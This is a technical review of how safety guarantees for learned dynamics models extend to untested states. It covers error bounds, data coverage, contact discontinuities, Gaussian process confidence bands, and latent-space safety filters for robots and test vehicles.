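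Engineers who need only a probabilistic guarantee can get one without learning a discrepancy function. They draw 691 random starts and run each to the end. If every run is safe, they can be 99.9% confident that at most 1% of starts drawn from the same distribution are unsafe. Dietrich and colleagues call this the holdout method. Learning a discrepancy function is worth the extra effort only if the engineers have other reasons, such as knowledge of the mechanics, to believe that the function holds for every run.

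### Later tools

*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that can use DryVR's learned bounds in scenarios with several vehicles. Verse verified a scenario with seven cars in 90 seconds, but its tubes can be very wide because it encloses the possible states in boxes, which don't capture the relationships between variables. When four vehicles braked in a line, the true gap between them was at least 11.5 m, but Verse could certify only 4.26 m. JuliaReach, a tool that requires equations, came close to the true value but took 447 seconds, compared with 22 for Verse.

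Li and colleagues also measured how an abrupt control law affects the learned bound, using the mass controller described above, updated 100 times a second. After one second, the box around the possible states was 1.21 times its initial size. It was 3.46 times its initial size when the actuator could move only in steps of 0.05, where two nearby runs could fall on opposite sides of a step and receive different commands.

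In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) use sampled deviations instead of the exponential formula. For a simulated racing drone, they sample pairs of nearby starts and record the largest deviation at each time step. They multiply this deviation by the constraint's Lipschitz constant and subtract the result from the safety margin along a simulated run. From 158 pairs, they conclude with 99.9% confidence that the violation probability is at most 10%.

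That limit applies to each time step separately, but a run is safe only if the margin holds at every step. The formula from Dietrich and colleagues gives a limit of about 30% for all 30 steps of their simulations together. The second run in each pair also repeats the control inputs of the first, so the recorded deviations do not include how the policy would react to the different state.

### When the simulator is itself a learned model

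DryVR's guarantee assumes that the simulator reproduces the real motion. If the simulator is a learned dynamics model, sampled runs show how quickly the model's runs separate from each other, but not how far they are from the real ones. Suppose the model's rate of change is wrong by at most w at every state the real system visits, and the distance between any two of the model's runs grows at a rate of at most γ at every moment. The real run from x′ then differs from the model's run from x by at most

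|x − x′| · e^(γt) + (w/γ) · (e^(γt) − 1)

For starts 0.01 apart and a model error w of 0.01 per second, the limit after 10 seconds is 4.43 if γ is 0.5, and two thirds of that comes from the model error. If γ is −0.5, the limit is 0.02, nearly all of it from the model error. Contraction keeps the effect of the model error small, but neither contraction nor further runs of the model remove it.

Engineers need measurements of the real system to determine the model's error. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses conformal calibration, which sets a limit on the model's prediction error over whole runs from held-out examples. The method also propagates the full set of starts through the model. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and applies to runs drawn from the same distribution as the recorded data.

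## How much data is needed, and where must it lie?

Engineers can measure a learned model's error only at the states and actions in their data. How much they can trust the model elsewhere depends on the distance to the nearest measurement, so where the measurements lie matters more than how many there are.

### Gaps matter more than counts

The fill distance of a data set is the largest distance from any point in a region to the nearest data point. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* describes it as the radius of the largest hole in the data. For a dynamics model, each data point pairs a state with an action, so a hole can be a state that never occurred, or an action that the system never took in a state it did visit.

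The power function is the factor σ(x) in the noise-free interpolation error bound σ(x)·‖f‖. It depends only on the kernel and the data locations, so engineers can compute it before they run any tests.

Suppose the tests must cover speeds from 50 to 52 km/h, and the model uses the squared exponential kernel with a variance of 1 m² and a length scale of 1 km/h. Three noise-free tests at 50, 51 and 52 km/h have a fill distance of 0.5 km/h, and σ stays below 0.14 m over the whole range. Three tests at 50, 50.1 and 50.2 km/h have a fill distance of 1.8 km/h, and σ reaches 0.83 m at 52 km/h. With a thousand tests at exactly 50 km/h, σ at 52 km/h would be 0.99 m.

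Repeating tests does help against measurement noise, up to a point. Lederer, Capone and colleagues (2020), in *How Training Data Impacts Performance in Learning-based Control*, use the M-fill distance φ, the radius of the smallest ball around a state that contains M samples. For a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of λ and samples with zero action, their bound becomes

σ²(x) ≤ 1 − exp(−φ²/ℓ²) / (1 + λ/M)

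If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the samples lie within a tenth of a length scale, the bound on σ is 0.46 for one sample, 0.18 for ten and 0.11 for a hundred. More samples at that distance never bring the bound below 0.10, so engineers need samples closer to x to lower it further.

Denser data also improve control. In *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, a simulated controller followed a planned path using models trained on uniform grids of up to 10,000 samples. As the grid became finer, both the tracking error (the distance between the actual and planned states) and the guaranteed limit on that error shrank. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023) found that the error and the limit fell at similar rates, although the limit was well above the actual error.

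### A region where the model can be trusted

Neural networks have no built-in σ, but a simpler argument works for any model. Let f be the true dynamics, f̂ the learned model and e = f − f̂ its error. Write z for a state-action pair and z̄ for the nearest training pair. The triangle inequality gives

|e(z)| ≤ |e(z) − e(z̄)| + |e(z̄)| ≤ L·|z − z̄| + |e(z̄)|

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the error. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, turn this into a single limit for a whole region. They replace the distance by the fill distance b and the training error by its largest value e_T:

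ε = L·b + e_T

In their one-dimensional example, a straight line approximates a curved function between −1 and 2. The error has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1919, no point in the interval is more than 0.3633 from a training point, and the largest training error is 0.1161. The model is therefore wrong by at most 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161, or about 0.186, anywhere in the interval. Filling the gaps with more data could lower this bound by at most 0.07. The rest is training error, which a straight line cannot remove because the function is curved.

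Knuth and colleagues call the region where the limit holds the trusted domain. They build it from balls of radius r around the training pairs, leaving out pairs where the model fits unusually badly. They estimate L from extra samples inside this domain, and the true constant may be larger outside it. The method assumes deterministic dynamics. If the dynamics were random, two samples with the same state and action could have different outcomes, and no finite L would fit both.

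### Why an accurate model needs fewer data

How far apart tests can be depends on how fast the model's error changes, not on how fast the dynamics change. Between 30 and 50 km/h, for example, the test vehicle's stopping margin falls by up to 0.5 m per km/h. To predict it to within 0.1 m from the nearest test alone, engineers need a test within 0.2 km/h of every speed, which takes 50 tests. If they instead use a braking formula that matches every test and whose error changes by at most 0.05 m per km/h, they need a test only within 2 km/h of every speed for the same accuracy, which takes five tests.

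The saving in samples multiplies with each additional input. In the quadrotor experiment by Knuth and colleagues, the estimated Lipschitz constant of the model's error was 0.22. The constant of the dynamics is at least 1, because moving the starting position by a metre also moves the next position by a metre. Without the model, the gaps between samples would have to be less than a quarter as wide. With 12 inputs (six state variables and six controls), that would take about 100 million times as many samples.

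A low training error is not enough to make L small, because a flexible network can pass through every data point and still vary widely between them. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, therefore train their model to reduce both the error and the steepest change in error between any two samples in a training batch.

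### Keeping a plan inside the domain

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal according to the learned model. The real system may end each step up to ε away from the prediction, so the plan must stay at least ε inside the edge of the trusted domain. If L is below 1 and r is greater than e_T/(1 − L), ε is smaller than r, and it is enough to check that each planned pair lies within r − ε of some training pair. For example, with L = 0.2, e_T = 0.08 and r = 0.2, ε is at most 0.12 and the plan must stay within 0.08 of the data.

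This buffer covers the error of one step, and over many steps the errors could add up. Feedback control prevents that. Knuth and colleagues use a model that is linear in the action, f̂(x, u) = a(x) + G(x)u. After each step, the controller measures the actual state x̃ and solves

a(x̃) + G(x̃)u = next planned state

for the action u. According to the model, this action returns the system to the plan in one step. The real system then lands within ε of the plan, however far along the run it is. The planner accepts a step only if such an action exists within the actuators' limits and no obstacle lies within ε.

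In general, the equation has a solution only if the system has at least as many controls as state variables. A car doesn't meet this condition, but a robot arm with a motor for each joint does if its state consists of the joint angles and its controls set the joint speeds.

The proof also has a gap. The correction changes the action as well as the state, so the corrected pair can lie more than ε from the planned pair and fall outside the trusted domain, where the error limit does not apply. Chou and colleagues close this gap in their later method by adding the largest possible correction to the buffer.

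Knuth and colleagues compared the method in simulation with a planner that used a learned model without these checks. The table shows the largest distance from the plan in any run with feedback.

| System | Training samples | Limit ε | Worst error with the checks | Worst error without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 9,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.21 |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | 9 million | 0.134 | 0.011 | 153.26 |
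| Robot arm, 7 joints | 2,475 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.265 |

Knuth and colleagues report the quadrotor's worst error as both 0.008 and 0.011. The comparison gave the unchecked planner an advantage, because it could use a model trained on more data and was scored on the better of two results. In the two-dimensional test, the worst error reached 93% of the limit, so it would have exceeded a much lower limit.

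Planning near the data was not enough without feedback. In the two-dimensional test, checked plans run without feedback drifted out of the trusted domain and missed by 12.8 on average, slightly more than the unchecked plans. Feedback also did not help plans that left the domain. For the quadrotor, it raised the unchecked planner's average error from 4.3 to 10.6, because the controller calculated its corrections from a model that was wrong outside the domain.

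The arm has 14 inputs, two more than the quadrotor, but its data set was less than 1/3,000 the size of the quadrotor's. Even a grid with two values per input would need 16,384 samples. The arm's samples came from an expert's movements and small random variations around them, so they covered a narrow region densely. The guarantee applies only to plans within that region.

The guarantee is also probabilistic because it depends on three estimated Lipschitz constants. Each estimate is intended to be high enough with 97.5% probability, which gives a probability of about 93% that all three are.

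### Systems with fewer controls than states

Chou and colleagues remove the requirement on the number of controls. Their controller does not return to the plan in one step but makes runs of the model contract towards it. They also replace the single limit ε with one that varies from place to place:

|e(z)| ≤ the smallest value of L·|z − zᵢ| + eᵢ over all training pairs zᵢ

where eᵢ is the model's error at zᵢ. The guaranteed tube around a plan is therefore narrower where the plan passes close to data that the model fits well. The planner rejects any plan whose tube touches an obstacle or leaves the trusted domain.

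A deviation from the plan can take the system further from the data, where the model error may be larger and add to the deviation. This weakens the contraction that the method can guarantee. For a simulated rope with 22 state variables and two controls, the guaranteed rate falls from 0.0625 to 0.020 per second. For a quadrotor with two controls, the published constants give a negative rate, so the guaranteed tube around the plan can widen as the plan gets longer.

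In simulation, Chou and colleagues compared their planner with four others that lacked the local limit, the trusted domain or both. The table shows how many runs left their guaranteed tube.

| Error limit | Stays in domain? | Car (50 runs) | Quadrotor (65 runs) | Rope (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local limit | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error | Yes | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error | Yes | 0, but no plan in 19 | No plan in any | 6 |
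| Largest training error | No | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Local limit | No | 43 | 65 | 9 |

Using the largest training error as the limit everywhere made the quadrotor's tubes too wide to fit inside the domain. For the rope, that limit could be too small, because the error between training points could exceed the largest error at any of them. The local limit avoided both problems, but only inside the domain where its Lipschitz constant was valid. Ten rope runs are few, however, since a method that fails in a quarter of runs would still have a 6% chance of no failures in ten.

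More recent work builds the distance to the data into the network. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) combines layers that have controlled Lipschitz constants with splines, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces that join at training points. The error limit grows with the distance to the nearest training point. In a simulation with several agents, the average collision rate fell from 1.8% to 1.1%. The limit is deterministic, but it holds only if the engineers know a valid Lipschitz constant for the true function.

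### How the need for data grows with dimension

With n samples on a regular grid in d dimensions, the fill distance shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). Halving the gap term L·b therefore takes 2^d times as many samples. Smoother functions need fewer samples. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness α, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* gives an upper limit on σ proportional to the fill distance raised to the power α. Halving that limit takes 2^(d/α) times as many samples.

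| Inputs (state variables plus controls) | Lipschitz limit | Matérn, α = 3/2 | Matérn, α = 5/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 | 64 times | 16 times | 5.3 times |
| 12 | 4,096 times | 256 times | 28 times |

No interpolation method can improve on the Matérn rates in the worst case. A smoother kernel can reduce the number of samples needed, but it describes a smaller class of functions, so the true dynamics are more likely to lie outside that class. If they do, σ may no longer measure the real error. With dense data, smoother kernels can also make the calculation very sensitive to rounding errors.

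Knowing the system's structure can reduce the amount of data needed much further. For linear systems, Schoellig and colleagues list a rank condition as the data requirement, which means the samples must vary in enough independent directions. If a system has six state variables and six controls, 12 noise-free samples in independent directions determine the dynamics everywhere, even far from the data. This guarantee holds only if the system is linear.

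### Data where the task needs them

Some states need denser data than others. Lederer and colleagues calculate the required density from a Lyapunov function. Model error can cancel part of the decrease in this function that the model predicts at each state. The larger the predicted decrease, the more error the system tolerates and the sparser the data can be. Engineers can find where to measure next by subtracting the permitted sample spacing from the actual spacing.

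The actions in the data matter too. In the systems that Lederer and colleagues study, one part of the acceleration does not depend on the action and another is proportional to it. Samples with small actions reveal the first part, and those with large actions the second. For a car, for example, engineers need coasting runs to measure drag and hard braking to measure the effect of the brakes.

Lederer and colleagues simulated a controller trained on 1,000 samples along the path it had to follow. The bound on its tracking error still peaked in two stretches where the samples covered the states well but not the actions. The samples in one stretch had only large actions, and those in the other had too few large ones.

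Anderson, Byl and Hespanha (2025), in *Experiment Design with Gaussian Process Regression with Applications to Chance-Constrained Control*, choose experiments by adjusting the plan step by step in the direction that most improves the controller's expected performance. In simulations, this outperformed the other selection methods they tried.

### When the policy changes

The number of training samples can support a guarantee about average error. In *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, Fabiani (2026) studies how much the state after T steps changes if one of N training samples is replaced. This depends on how strongly one sample affects the learned function, an effect often proportional to 1/N, and on whether the system damps or amplifies the change.

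From this, a standard theorem bounds how far the average loss on new data can exceed the average loss on the training data. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with 99% confidence the excess is at most 0.19 for 1,000 training samples and 0.02 for 100,000. The theorem applies only when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, which may not hold under a new policy.

Suppose all recorded runs of the test vehicle began at 50 km/h or less, and the old policy always braked at 8 m/s² from 20 m before the barrier. The vehicle was therefore never travelling faster than about 32 km/h when it was 13 m away. A new policy that waits until 13 m to brake can reach that point at 50 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s² should then stop the vehicle almost a metre short of the barrier, but the data contain no state close to 50 km/h at 13 m, however many runs the engineers recorded.

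Optimising a policy against the model makes the problem worse. *Learning from Observation* (2025) warns that such a policy may reach states and actions unlike those in the data, where the model predicts wrongly. *RENEW* (2026) explains that the optimiser looks for plans with the best predicted outcome, so it favours those where the model's errors make the outcome look better than it would be. A low average error on recorded data gives little protection against this. In the rope experiment, a planner without the trusted domain produced a motion that the real dynamics could not follow.

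Engineers do not always need new data for a new policy. A dynamics model predicts the result of an action in a state, whichever policy chose the action. If the old data include similar actions in similar states, the model's error limit still applies, although the engineers must recompute the safety result. To check this, they can simulate the new policy in the model and measure the distance from each state-action pair to the nearest training pair. Once a simulated run leaves the trusted domain, the rest of that run is unreliable, even if it returns to familiar states.

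## What makes the transfer fail?

Engineers can state their smoothness assumption as a Lipschitz constant, a kernel with a norm bound, or a rate at which runs separate. Each form can be wrong either because the system's behaviour jumps at some state or because it changes smoothly but faster than the engineers assumed.

### Impact, sticking and slipping

Solid bodies cannot pass through each other, so their velocities change almost instantly when they collide. *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) illustrates this with a point mass that starts 1 m above the ground and comes to rest when it lands. If the mass is thrown upwards at 3.90 m/s, after one second it has just landed and its velocity is zero. If it is thrown at 3.91 m/s, after one second it is still 5 mm above the ground and falling at 5.9 m/s.

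This jump has little effect, because less than a thousandth of a second later the faster mass has landed too and both are at rest on the ground. If safety depends only on position, one throw is good evidence about the other. But any check that needs a Lipschitz constant for a single step would still fail, because the next velocity doesn't have one.

Other jumps have lasting effects. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) give the example of a block landing on one corner. Which way the block tips depends on whether its centre of mass is slightly to the left or right of that corner, so two almost identical starts can lead to very different states.

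Friction can have the same effect. It keeps two surfaces from sliding until the force pushing them sideways exceeds a limit, which is proportional to the force pressing them together. *Hybrid-time PINNs* (Tripathi and Raissi, 2026) simulates a robot that pulls a tightly fitted pin out of its housing through a spring. The pin stays in place until the pull exceeds the limit, then it slips and the friction drops.

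The test vehicle's tyres behave similarly if its wheels lock. Suppose gripping tyres slow the vehicle at 8 m/s² and sliding tyres at 6 m/s², and the wheels lock at any speed above 50.1 km/h. From 50.1 km/h the vehicle stops 0.45 m short of the barrier, but from any higher speed it overruns by at least 3.6 m. The test at 50 km/h does not reveal this jump. Because of the jump, the margin has no Lipschitz constant, and no norm ceiling can be valid under any of the kernels discussed so far, since their RKHSs contain only continuous functions.

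Real contact is a steep change rather than a jump, because materials deform. If the wheels locked gradually between 50.1 and 50.2 km/h, the margin would fall by about 4 m over that 0.1 km/h, giving it a Lipschitz constant of about 40 m per km/h. A margin of 0.5 m would then certify only 0.0125 km/h instead of 0.25 km/h.

### What stiffness does to a learned model

The stiffer two bodies are, the faster their velocities change on impact. Parmar and colleagues tested whether stiffness alone makes dynamics harder to learn. They simulated tosses of a 10 cm cube at three stiffness settings, kept everything else the same, and tuned a neural network separately for each setting. Even at the stiffest setting, the cube sank up to 12 mm into the ground, so the contact was far softer than contact between most real objects.

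Some of the added difficulty would affect any model. Given slightly noisy measurements, even the exact simulator had 26 times as much squared error in predicting the next velocity at the hardest setting as at the softest. But this doesn't fully explain how much worse the networks became. When predicting a third of a second ahead, networks trained on 5,000 hard tosses did worse than networks trained on 50 soft ones. Increasing the data from 50 to 5,000 tosses reduced the gap between test and training error by a factor of more than 100 at the two softer settings, but by less than 10 at the hardest.

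Parmar and colleagues attribute part of this to a bias in training. Many functions fit the same data, and the usual training methods tend to produce a smooth one. Smoothness helps for most of the motion but is wrong at the moment of contact.

More data cannot fully solve the problem for a continuous model. If the true function jumps, a continuous model must be wrong by at least half the size of the jump at some states right next to it, which is 2 m for the locking wheels. An error limit calculated from training points on one side of the jump would not reveal this error.

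Tripathi and Raissi prove a related result for physics-informed neural networks, which learn a path over time and are penalized for violating known equations of motion. Suppose the true path jumps by ρ and a smooth network stays within ε of it. For small ε, the penalty near the jump is then at least about ρ²/(2ε). Halving ε doubles this minimum, so the network cannot both fit the data closely and satisfy the equations near the jump.

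Their example is a simulated ball that bounces four times in 2.5 seconds, with 50 noisy measurements of its height. A single network trained only on the measurements fitted them closely, but between measurements its path reached the ground once instead of four times and dipped more than 3 m below it. A single network that also had to obey the physics could not fit both the physics and the measurements.

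### Getting the jumps from geometry

The velocity of a falling object jumps on impact, but its distance to the ground changes smoothly. ContactNets therefore learns the distances between bodies and the directions in which contact forces act. A standard contact solver then calculates the forces that keep the bodies from passing through each other, and these forces produce the jumps in velocity.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested ContactNets on 570 real tosses of an acrylic cube onto a wooden surface. After training on 32 tosses, it predicted position about as well as the best conventional network trained on 256, and it predicted rotation better. In the conventional network's predictions, the cube sank into the surface by more than 20% of its width on average, compared with just under 2% for the simpler of the two ContactNets models. The method requires exact knowledge of how the object moves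 without contact, and it assumes rigid bodies that do not bounce.

Even with this method, a small error in the learned geometry moves the jump. If the learned ground is 1 cm too low in the point-mass example, the predicted jump moves from 3.905 to 3.895 m/s. For starting speeds between those two values, the predicted velocity is wrong by the full 5.9 m/s. Engineers would therefore need a margin around the predicted jump large enough to cover the error in the geometry.

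*Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) points out that graph neural networks, which represent objects as connected points, have learned rigid contact, contrary to earlier claims. But *TwinTrack* (2025) still says that standard networks handle discontinuities poorly because they are biased towards smooth functions. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) first infers whether objects are touching, then uses that to predict their motion. In its examples, this captured abrupt changes in contact, while predictors that ignored contact drifted from the true path.

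The latest systems still leave much of the contact problem to conventional physics. *FlashNeRD* (Ataei, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary geometry to detect collisions and gives the network the position, direction and gap of each contact. In one test, a controller used different models to plan how a simulated four-legged robot should climb onto a platform. The robot climbed all six platforms with this model, but only one with an older model that checked for contact at 20 fixed points. The network architecture also differed, so the test does not isolate the effect of the contact information.

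When a robot hand turns a cube, FlashNeRD leaves even more to the simulator. The network predicts only how the hand would move without contact, and the simulator computes all the contact forces. These models are useful for planning and training, but Ataei and colleagues give no error bound. On a simulated humanoid robot, the prediction error averaged 7% over 15 steps and 30% over 200, as a percentage of the normal variation in the state.

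Engineers who know what kinds of jump can occur can also use Tripathi and Raissi's method, which fits a separate network to each interval between jumps and estimates the jump times and the unknown physical constants together. For the bouncing ball, the method found all four impacts to within 2 ms and estimated that the ball keeps 80.03% of its speed at each bounce, compared with a true value of 80%. For the pin, it estimated the two friction coefficients with errors of 0.1% and 1.7%. Both tests were simulations, and the method must be given the possible modes and the form of the conditions for switching between them. It also tries every possible sequence of modes, and if each mode has two exits, ten jumps allow more than a thousand sequences.

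If engineers can locate a jump in this way, they can test and certify the states on each side separately. A test at 50 km/h would then count as evidence only for speeds at which the wheels still grip.

### An error band set by hand

A smooth system can also violate a safety prediction if the error band is too narrow. For the error bound β·σ(x) to be valid, β must be at least as large as the norm ceiling, but many implementations fix β at a value such as 2, 3 or 4. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports experiments with β = 2.

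The researchers generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, using a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.14. Each function had an RKHS norm of 10, so a valid β had to be above 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the same kernel and length scale to each data set, and checked whether the whole function lay inside the band.

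On average, the function left the band for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the shortcut worked well for some functions and failed most of the time for others. But the measurements covered only the range from 0 to 1. Far from the data, the band extends only to ±2, while a function with a norm of 10 can take values up to 10. Many of the failures may have occurred there, at states a careful engineer would not have certified.

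A second experiment tested whether the narrow band leads to unsafe choices. The researchers ran SafeOpt, the algorithm that expands a set of known safe states, 10,000 times on one of these functions. They gave it a valid Lipschitz constant, 10% above the steepest slope they found. SafeOpt made at least one unsafe query in 2,862 runs with β = 2, and none when they calculated β from the correct formula and the true norm. The kernel was correct in both cases, so the failures came only from setting β = 2.

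That function was the worst of the 100. The table shows results for all of them, including two cases where the formula for β was correct but the norm ceiling B was not.

| Setting | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe query, average | Same, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
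| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

Performance here is how close the algorithm came to the function's highest value, on a scale where the safety threshold is 0%. The unsafe settings score higher than the correct one, so engineers who judge a setting by its performance would tend to choose a band that is too narrow.

### A length scale that is too long

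The bound also fails if the true function varies over shorter distances than the kernel assumes. In the vehicle example, one noise-free test with a margin of 0.5 m certified speeds within 0.254 km/h of the tested speed, using a length scale of 1 km/h and a norm ceiling of 2. If the true length scale is 0.5 km/h and the ceiling stays the same, the certified distance halves to 0.127 km/h. At 0.254 km/h from the tested speed, where the engineers believed the vehicle was safe, the correct bound allows an overrun of up to 48 cm.

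Raising the norm ceiling may not fix this. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* notes that a function in the RKHS of one squared exponential kernel may lie outside that of another with a different length scale. For example, a single bump with a length scale of 0.5 km/h has an infinite norm under the kernel with a length scale of 1 km/h, so no finite ceiling is valid.

Another of its experiments, this time with Matérn kernels, gave the Gaussian process a length scale four times too long. SafeOpt made unsafe queries in 12.57% of runs, even with β calculated from the formula. When the length scale was right, using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel made little difference to performance. The researchers suspect that the length scale matters more than the choice between these two kernels.

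Engineers usually choose the length scale that makes the recorded data most probable under the Gaussian process. This can be risky with few data, as *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) explains, because short and long length scales may fit the measurements almost equally well. The most probable value can then be much too long, which makes σ too small between the measurements.

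Their remedy starts from a prior distribution over length scales, which they update with the data. They then find an interval that contains the true length scale with, say, 95% probability, and calculate σ from the shortest length scale in the interval. The guarantee requires a multiplier of

γ · ( β + 2‖y‖/√λ )

where β is the largest multiplier needed for any length scale in the interval, ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared measurements and √λ is the standard deviation of the noise. The factor γ is at least 1 and grows with the width of the interval.

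This multiplier can be too large to use. For the vehicle, with a measurement of 0.5 m and noise of 5 cm, the second term in the brackets is 20. At the tested speed, σ is 5 cm, so the error band extends at least 1 m either way, and the engineers could not certify even that speed. Capone and colleagues allow a smaller second term if the predictions hardly change between length scales.

The experiments used √2 for every method instead of the theoretical multiplier. The table shows how often test measurements fell outside the band.

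| Data set | Training points | One fitted length scale | Average over length scales | Shortest plausible length scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 200 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Atmospheric CO₂ | 50 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Boston house prices | 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |

A correct Gaussian model would miss 16% of points with this multiplier. With the fitted length scale, the model missed far more than that on the robot arm, the data set closest to a learned dynamics model. The published formula compares noisy measurements with a band for the noise-free function, so noise may account for some of the misses. The comparison supports using a shorter length scale than the best-fitting one, but the theorem does not cover the bands in the table.

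The approach also assumes the true function is a random draw from a Gaussian process. Capone and colleagues know of no equivalent for a fixed function with a bounded norm.

### Why engineers cannot supply the norm ceiling

Even with the correct kernel and length scale, the frequentist bound needs a valid upper bound on the RKHS norm. There are several exact descriptions of this norm, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* examines whether any of them could provide a numerical value in practice.

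One description of the norm builds it up from the function's values at finitely many points, but those values must be exact, and any finite set of points gives only a lower bound. Another description expresses the norm as a weighted sum of the function's components, and a third treats it as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. These two help explain what a large norm means, but neither provides a way to derive an upper bound from ordinary engineering knowledge.

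Knowing the maximum slope is not enough either. Under the squared exponential kernel, a norm ceiling implies a limit on the slope, but the reverse is not true. For example, a kink in the margin at the speed where an electronic brake assistant switches on makes the norm infinite, even if the margin never changes by more than 2 m per km/h.

Setting a very high ceiling to avoid the problem can prevent runs from starting. In the experiments above, this happened in 68% of runs when the ceiling was only twice the true norm. Engineers also cannot easily judge whether a given ceiling is high, because the norm has no direct physical meaning. They cannot find the right value by trial and error on the real system either, since the first unsafe trial may cause the damage they want to prevent.

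In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) also call it highly unrealistic to assume that the ceiling is known. They estimate it from data instead, which requires an assumption about how the true function relates to randomly generated ones.

### Relying on a slope and a noise limit

The researchers behind the β = 2 experiments propose an alternative called Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It still uses a Gaussian process to decide which measurement would be most useful, but not to decide what is safe. If a measurement at x₀ gave the value y, LoSBO admits every state x for which

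y − E − L·d(x, x₀) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. This is SafeOpt's expansion rule with y − E in place of the Gaussian process's lower bound.

If E and L are valid, the true value at x₀ is at least y − E, so every admitted state is certain to be safe, not just highly likely to be. For the vehicle, a measured margin of 0.5 m, an error of at most 5 cm and a limit of 2 m per km/h certify a speed change of up to 0.225 km/h. The engineers need no kernel, length scale or norm ceiling for this.

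In tests on 100 functions, LoSBO made no unsafe queries, and only 0.018% of its runs never started. Its final performance was 90.9%, compared with 82.5% for SafeOpt with the correct norm. LoSBO could use β = 2 to choose its measurements because an overconfident band cannot make it unsafe.

LoSBO made no unsafe queries, as the proof guarantees, because the researchers calculated L from the true functions and limited the noise. The experiments therefore show that LoSBO searches efficiently, but they do not test whether engineers can find a valid L. All the functions in this comparison had a single input, and each run had only 20 measurements. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO is not guaranteed to explore everything it safely could. The researchers suspect that it fails to do so in some unusual cases, but they observed none.

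LoSBO also gives up some of what a valid kernel can provide, such as certifying all the speeds between two tests 1.2 km/h apart.

One objection is that engineers must also know L and E. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* acknowledges this and leaves practitioners to judge the assumptions case by case. It suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Estimating L from measurements on the real system would be circular, because those measurements must already be safe.

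The noise limit, E, can also fail. If the measurement error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 cm, it can exceed any value of E. With E set to 15 cm, a single reading has a 0.13% chance of being too high by more than E. Over 100 tests, the chance of at least one such reading rises to about one in eight.

Still, L and E have a physical meaning that the norm lacks, so engineers can at least argue about them. Near 50 km/h, the braking formula implies a slope of less than 2 m per km/h if the deceleration is at least 2 m/s² and does not change with speed. Engineers can check both conditions by inspecting the brakes and tyres. If the wheels lock above 50.1 km/h, the deceleration does change with speed. LoSBO would then certify speeds up to 50.225 km/h, where the vehicle would overrun by more than 3.6 m.

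## Do states that a learned encoder places close together share their safety?

So far, engineers have chosen the numbers that describe the system, such as speed and distance to the barrier. A robot that works from camera images instead observes thousands of pixel values, most of which have nothing to do with safety. A world model learns a shorter description. Its encoder E turns the observation y into a latent state z = E(y), often a few hundred numbers long, and its learned dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.

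Engineers may want to extend a safety result from one latent state to nearby ones. This works only if states that are close in the latent space are similarly safe in the real system, and the usual training methods do not ensure that.

### Filtering actions in latent space

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, developed latent safety filters for failures that people can easily recognise in an image but can hardly write as an equation, such as sweets spilling from an open bag. The filter checks each action that the robot's policy proposes, and accepts or replaces it. The method works as follows:

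1. Train a world model on recorded images and actions.
2. Train a classifier ℓ(z) on labelled images, so that it is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures.
3. Use reinforcement learning inside the world model to find a safety value V that satisfies V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxᵤ V(f(z, u)) }, where f is the latent dynamics model.
4. During operation, predict the latent state that follows the proposed action. If V is above a threshold there, accept the action. Otherwise, replace it with the action that leads to the highest V.

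V(z) is the lowest value ℓ reaches from z onward if the robot always takes the safest action. A negative V means that, according to the model, the robot can no longer avoid failure. For example, if the arm jerks the bag upwards, V can turn negative before anything spills.

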